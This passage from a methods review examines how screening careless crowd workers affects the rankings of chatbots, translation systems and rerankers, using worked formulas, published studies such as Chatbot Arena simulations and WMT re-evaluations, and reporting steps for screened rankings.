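| Copied scores within a video | the same rating for every question about a video |
| Distance from peers | an average difference of more than 1.8 points from others' ratings of the same video |
| Behaviour | a median of less than 30 seconds on the page, or never playing a video |

A standard deviation below 0.3 is a strict criterion, because someone who uses only two neighbouring ratings meets it only if fewer than one in ten of their ratings differs from the rest. The peer signal alone could not disqualify anyone, because honest people can be strict or lenient. The procedure removed 107 people (23%) and left 352.

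Lin and colleagues call the four signals mutually independent and say they removed people only when several were abnormal. But they describe the removals more loosely, with constant or near-constant scoring as the most common reason and copied scores as something that could also be enough. These two signals overlap, because anyone who gives everything the same rating automatically copies scores within every video. Requiring both therefore gives such a person no extra protection from removal.

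The rule is also bad at catching guessers. If peers use all five ratings equally often, someone who picks ratings at random differs from them by 1.6 points on average, which is below the 1.8 limit. The average difference is even smaller if peers stay near the middle of the scale. A guesser's ratings also vary, and are almost never the same for every question about a video. Someone who played the videos, waited half a minute and clicked at random would usually pass all four checks. The rule mainly catches fixed responders and people who skip the videos.

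Adding each person's correlation with their peers would help only a little. With 13 videos, a guesser's correlation on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.29 from luck. Averaging over the three questions that applied to every video lowers that to about 0.17, if the guesser answers each question independently. A low correlation could support flagging someone who also rushed through the task, but would rarely justify removing them by itself.

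## How screening changes the ranking of systems

Most teams screen workers to get a trustworthy ranking of systems. Workers who guess at random weaken the ranking by a predictable amount but reverse it only in certain circumstances. Careless screening can also reverse it.

### How random votes shrink a lead

Suppose chatbot X beats chatbot Y in a share p of honest votes, and a share e of all votes are random. The random votes split evenly between the two, so

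observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e/2 = 1/2 + (1 − e)(p − 1/2)

If a fraction e of the votes are random, system X's observed lead over a 50% win rate is its true lead multiplied by 1 − e. For example, if X's true win rate p is 0.60 and a fifth of the votes are random, its observed win rate is 0.58. On the Elo scale, where the gap is 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)), X's lead falls from about 70 points to 56.

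The number of votes needed to confirm a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so this study needs 1 / 0.8², or about 1.56 times as many votes. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, it needs about 304 votes instead of 194. With only 50 votes, the chance that the worse chatbot comes out ahead rises from about 8% to 13%, counting a tie as half.

### When guessers change the order

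If all systems face the same opponents and get the same share of random votes, their expected order stays the same, because a higher true win rate always gives a higher observed one. The same is true of average ratings. Guessers then make the ranking noisier but don't favour any system.

Random guessers can reverse the ranking of two systems if one system gets more of their votes than the other. Suppose the team compares X and Y with a common baseline chatbot, which X beats in 60% of honest votes and Y in 58%. If 40% of X's votes are guesses and none of Y's are, X scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.56 and falls behind Y. The same reversal happens whenever guesses make up more than 20% of X's votes and none of Y's.

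This could happen if the team collects the votes for X and Y at different times. Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 crowdsourced tests of synthetic speech and found that at least one kind of cheating became more common over time if nobody checked for it. A system added to the study late may therefore get more guesses than the others. The simplest protection is to have every worker judge all the systems in equal proportions, so that each guesser affects them all equally.

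Random votes can reverse an Elo ranking even when every pairing gets the same share of them, if the systems face different opponents. They shrink large rating gaps proportionally more than small ones, which penalises a system that mainly plays weak opponents. Suppose X plays only a weak chatbot, W, while Y plays only a strong one, S, which also plays W. If X has a large lead over W, while Y's lead over S and S's lead over W are both smaller, random votes can move Y above X.

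| Comparison | Honest win rate | Elo gap | Win rate with 20% random votes | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against W | 95% | 512 | 86% | 315 |
| S against W | 91% | 402 | 83% | 273 |
| Y against S | 64% | 100 | 61% | 79 |

With honest votes, X leads W by 512 points and Y leads W by 502. With 20% random votes, X leads W by 315 points and Y leads W by 352.

### What screening gains and costs

If a share e of N votes is random, the votes provide about as much evidence for one system's small lead over another as N(1 − e)² honest votes. With 10% random votes, that is 81% of N. Removing all the random votes and no others would raise this to 90%.

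In practice, screening also removes honest workers. If the remaining honest votes are a share h of the original total and the remaining random votes are a share g, together they provide as much evidence as honest votes numbering h² / (h + g) of the original total. The next table applies this formula to the earlier study of 200 workers, including 20 guessers, when the team removes everyone whose kappa is below zero.

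| Items per worker | Guessers removed | Honest workers removed | Evidence left, as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| 20 | 41% | 13% | 73% |
| 50 | 45% | 6% | 80% |
| 100 | 46% | 2% | 83% |
| 200 | 47% | 0.2% | 85% |
| Perfect screening | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 20 items per worker, screening makes the team worse than no screening, because the harm from losing honest votes outweighs the benefit of removing guesses. Screening helps only slightly at 100 items, and at 200 it still achieves less than half of the possible gain.

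Screening can also reverse a ranking when nobody is guessing. Suppose 60% of the workers choose X over Y 55% of the time, and the other 40% have different tastes and choose X only 35% of the time. All of them are careful, and Y wins with 53% of the votes. An agreement rule mostly removes people from the second group, because they agree less with their peers. If it removes three-quarters of that group and nobody else, X wins with 52%.

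### Speech preference tests

Buchholz and Latorre provided early direct evidence that screening can help. They had workers compare text-to-speech systems by saying which speech they preferred, developed metrics for detecting cheaters, and found that excluding the cheaters improved the test outcomes.

In such tests, a wider gap between two systems after screening can have several causes and is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a test splits 56% to 44%, a gap of 12 points, and screening widens the gap to 14. The dilution formula predicts this if about 14% of the votes were random and the rule removed exactly those. Even then, the result becomes only slightly more significant. With 14% fewer votes, the standard error is larger, so the lead measured in standard errors grows by only about 8%.

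Losing votes can also widen a gap by itself, because smaller samples are noisier and noise makes the gap between two equally good systems look larger on average. You can measure this effect by removing the same number of workers at random. This test does not rule out that the screening rule removed honest workers who preferred the less popular system. In the example, deleting 1.8% of the votes would widen the gap to 14 points if all the deleted votes were for the losing system.

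An excluded worker may therefore have listened carefully, and a team can drop the answers from its analysis and still pay for the work.

### Random votes on Chatbot Arena

Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting on 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the recorded votes as the truth, replaced some of them with random ones, and measured how the ranks of three arbitrarily chosen models changed.

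| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Llama-2-13b-chat fell before it rose, which suggests that much of the movement was due to chance. An average model in this dataset has about 1,700 votes. Replacing 10% of them with coin flips typically shifts its win rate by about half a percentage point, or 4 Elo points. That can be enough to move it past several others when their ratings are close.

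Random votes did not help any particular kind of model. When the researchers instead made 10% of the votes favour the model they were testing, all three models rose. Llama-2-7b-chat went from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 from 36th to 29th. So votes that all favour the same model can distort a ranking more than the same number of random votes.

Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has measured what share of visitors vote carelessly, so the simulation does not show how wrong the real leaderboard is. The recorded votes must already contain some careless ones, so the "original" ranks are noisy too.

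### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Arena-style ratings, to all the votes.
2. Take two closely ranked systems and estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
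3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed.

Every flip the method reports is real because the refit in step 4 is exact. The method may miss some smaller sets, though, because the estimate in step 2 is approximate.

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
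| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places on Chatbot Arena. The two votes that decided their order were both losses by one of them to much weaker chatbots, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because the rating model gives the stronger side a higher chance of winning. If a chatbot should win 90% of its games against an opponent, one loss lowers its rating as much as nine wins raise it. A guesser produces an upset half the time, so guesses distort the ratings most when the two chatbots are unevenly matched.

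Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them, and they found that a ranking's sensitivity to removing data depends on the size of the gap. They also found that removing just 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking, so first place can be fragile outside crowdsourcing and AI too.

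The top two chatbots were effectively tied, and a screening rule that removes 1% of the votes deletes hundreds of them. By a rough calculation, if each of the top two had a few thousand votes, removing a random 1% would swap them about a third of the time. A new leader after screening would then not be evidence that the removed workers were careless.

### When different raters produce a different ranking

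Screening a crowd cannot correct a ranking if the remaining workers use a different standard from the one the study needs. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Professional translators marked every error in the output of ten "systems" per language pair, including some human translators. A minor error usually counted as 1 point and a major one as 5. Each system's score was its average points per segment (roughly a sentence).

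They compared this ranking with WMT's official one and with two rankings from a simpler task, in which raters scored each segment from 0 to 6. Crowd workers did this task for one ranking, and a separate group of professionals did it for the other. The next table shows how many pairs of systems each ranking puts in the opposite order from the error-marking translators' ranking.

| Ranking | Chinese to English | English to German |
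|---|---|---|
| Official WMT ratings | 18 of 36 | 16 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 18 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 0 of 45, with one tie | 1 of 45 |

For Chinese to English, the official ratings came from crowd workers and were no better than chance at ordering pairs of systems. Freitag and colleagues report a negative correlation between these ratings and the professionals' scores. Much of the negative correlation comes from one human translation, which the crowd workers ranked last and the professionals ranked above every machine system. Among the eight machine systems, the two groups disagreed on the order of 10 of the 28 pairs.

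WMT had already removed the ratings of workers it considered untrustworthy, so these results come from a screened crowd. The evaluations also differed in more than their raters. WMT's Chinese-to-English workers compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and fewer than one rating per segment remained after the quality checks.

The two rankings on the 0–6 scale make a fairer comparison. In Chinese to English, seven of the crowd's ten averages were between 5.03 and 5.11, so chance could account for many of the reversed pairs. Crowd workers also rated each segment only once, while the professionals rated it three times, which favours the professionals. In English to German, the crowd ordered 41 of 45 pairs of systems the same way as the professionals.

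A shared preference also affected the rankings. One of the German human translations was a deliberate paraphrase. The professionals who marked errors ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth and WMT's mix of researchers and translators ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Checking agreement with peers cannot reveal a preference that the peers share, which also seemed to be a problem in the crowd ratings of news summaries.

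### Two studies where screening changed little

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, tested a new way of scoring rerankers, which are programs that put search results in a better order. Annotators graded the top five results from pairs of rerankers. In the 185 comparisons where only one scoring method, old or new, agreed with the annotators about which reranker was better, it was the new method 72.4% of the time.

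A separate quality-control team could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to either scoring method, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with others. It excluded one person, and putting that person's 14 reviews back changed the main figure from 72.4% to 72.3%.

The change is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 66.0% to 78.9%. But the 14 excluded reviews are only about 1.5% of the total, so removing them was unlikely to change the result much. The test shows that this exclusion was harmless, but gives little evidence about the effect of a rule that removes a fifth of the workers.

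*Knowing When Not to Answer* compared a chatbot's answers to questions within its knowledge base with its answers to questions outside it. Under its registered kappa rule, it removed three of ten annotators from the relevance ratings and four from the correctness ratings, which makes it a harder test of whether screening changes the ranking. The next table gives the average ratings for both kinds of question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

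| Quality | All ten annotators: inside, outside | After screening: inside, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.70, 4.38 | 4.71, 4.37 |
| Correctness | 4.33, 4.33 | 4.41, 4.37 |

The conclusions are the same either way. Answers to outside questions were significantly less relevant but not significantly less correct.

These figures also suggest that the removed annotators were not guessing. The gap in relevance was 0.34 points after screening. If the three removed annotators had guessed, including their ratings would have reduced it to about 0.24, but the gap before screening was 0.32. They must therefore have rated the inside questions roughly 0.27 points higher, nearly as large a gap as in everyone else's ratings. This estimate is rough because the study replaced some ratings after the removals. The removed annotators' kappas were probably low because 73% of all relevance ratings were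 5s, and kappa falls when one label dominates.

Screening is least likely to change a ranking when the gaps between systems are large and each system's score averages many judgments. Bonagiri and colleagues' ranking of six chatbots likewise held when the voting method changed.

### How many workers a ranking needs

A ranking can also depend on which workers took part. Workers have their own habits and tastes, so 30 votes from one person are less informative than 30 votes from 30 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

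One study simulated comparisons between two models by drawing ratings from real datasets. The first model's answers matched the human raters' pattern. The second model's did too, except that a fixed share were random. The goal was to find how many human ratings a test needs to show that the second model is worse.

They simulated the raters in two ways. One gave each item a new set of raters, as many significance tests implicitly assume. The other followed each rater across all the items that rater judged. The table shows the smallest number of ratings, among the totals they tried, that gave a significant result.

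| Dataset and measure | Share of random answers | Fresh raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, average error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES), accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES), accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

Following the raters generally made the results less significant. In the third row, both methods need 5,000 ratings, but the p-value rises from 0.019 to 0.045. The increases in the table are approximate because the researchers tried only certain totals, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500. For accuracy on toxic comments, the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

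The best number of raters per item also rose, from 9 to 20 for average error on toxic comments and from 40 to 100 on DICES. Pandita and colleagues advise creators of evaluation datasets to consider collecting more than the usual three to five ratings per item. They tested models that predict human labels, so their exact totals do not apply to a chatbot ranking, but a ranking has the same problem.

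For a comparison of two chatbots, a simple formula gives the number of workers. Suppose each worker casts m votes, and workers differ in how often they prefer X, with a standard deviation of τ. With W workers, the standard error of X's win rate is about

√((τ² + (1/4 − τ²) / m) / W)

Suppose τ is 0.15, so that some workers choose X 45% of the time and others 75%.

| Design | Total votes | Standard error | Standard error if all votes were independent |
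|---|---|---|---|
| 50 workers, 30 votes each | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 workers, 60 votes each | 3,000 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 workers, 30 votes each | 3,000 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 workers, 15 votes each | 3,000 | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

Doubling the votes per worker hardly helps, but doubling the number of workers does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of δ over 50% at the 0.05 level, the study needs

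W = (2.8 / δ)² × (τ² + (1/4 − τ²) / m)

workers. With 30 votes each, that is about 24 workers for a 10-point lead, 94 for a 5-point lead and 590 for a 2-point lead. Below 71 workers, no number of votes per worker is enough for a 5-point lead.

Spreading a fixed number of votes over more workers can make a ranking more reliable, but screening works only when each worker judges many items. Suppose the true lead is 5 points, 10% of the workers guess, and the team can afford 3,000 votes. With 50 workers casting 60 votes each, removing every guesser leaves a lead of about 2.1 standard errors. With 200 workers casting 15 votes each and no screening, the lead shrinks to 4.5 points but is about 3.3 standard errors. When workers differ as much as in this example, a team that only wants to rank systems should recruit more people before trying to catch guessers. A team that must judge individual workers,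 for example to decide whom to invite back, needs more items from each of them.

### How to report a screened ranking

Readers need to know whether the ranking depends on the screening. A team can show this in seven steps:

1. Fix the rule before seeing any results. Write down the statistic, the reference, the minimum number of items and the cut-off, and register them publicly if possible.
2. Apply the rule without knowing how it affects the systems. Hide the systems' names, or give the job to a separate team as Schmidt and colleagues did. The rule should not use system scores either, as the CROWDMOS rule does.
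3. Publish the ranking with and without screening, along with the number of workers and votes removed for each system. If one system loses far more votes than the others, either guessers were unevenly spread or the rule works against people who like that system.
4. Repeat the ranking over a range of cut-offs, for example kappas from −0.1 to 0.2. A lead that exists only between 0.08 and 0.12 is weak evidence.
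5. Remove the same number of workers at random, with similar numbers of votes, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the ranking often changes as much as it did after screening, the change could be due to the smaller sample alone.
6. Rank the systems using only the removed workers. Guessers give every system about the same score, whereas people with a different taste produce a clear ranking of their own. If the removed workers have a clear favourite, the rule probably removed opinions as well as noise.
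7. Draw a new set of workers from the full list at random, with replacement, keeping each worker's votes together. Apply the screening rule to the new set and rank the systems again. Repeat this 1,000 times and report how often each system beats the one below it.

Drawing with replacement in step 7 includes some workers twice. The two copies agree perfectly with each other, which makes the worker look reliable, so the script must leave out a worker's own copies when it chooses that worker's peers.

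The team can also remove one worker at a time and rank the systems again. If a single person's votes decide first place, it should report a tie.

Suppose X leads Y by 4 points before screening and by 5 points after it, and removing workers at random gives leads between 3 and 6. Screening made no detectable difference, so the team can report the unscreened ranking and keep all the votes. If X instead trails by 2 points before screening and leads by 3 after it, while removing workers at random never puts X ahead, the result depends on which workers were removed. The team should then report both rankings and check those workers by other means, such as repeated items or page logs.

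These checks need the full table of judgments, with a consistent code for each worker. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often leave out these codes. Adding random codes takes almost no effort and lets readers apply a different screening rule, although a team should first check that the votes themselves don't identify anyone.
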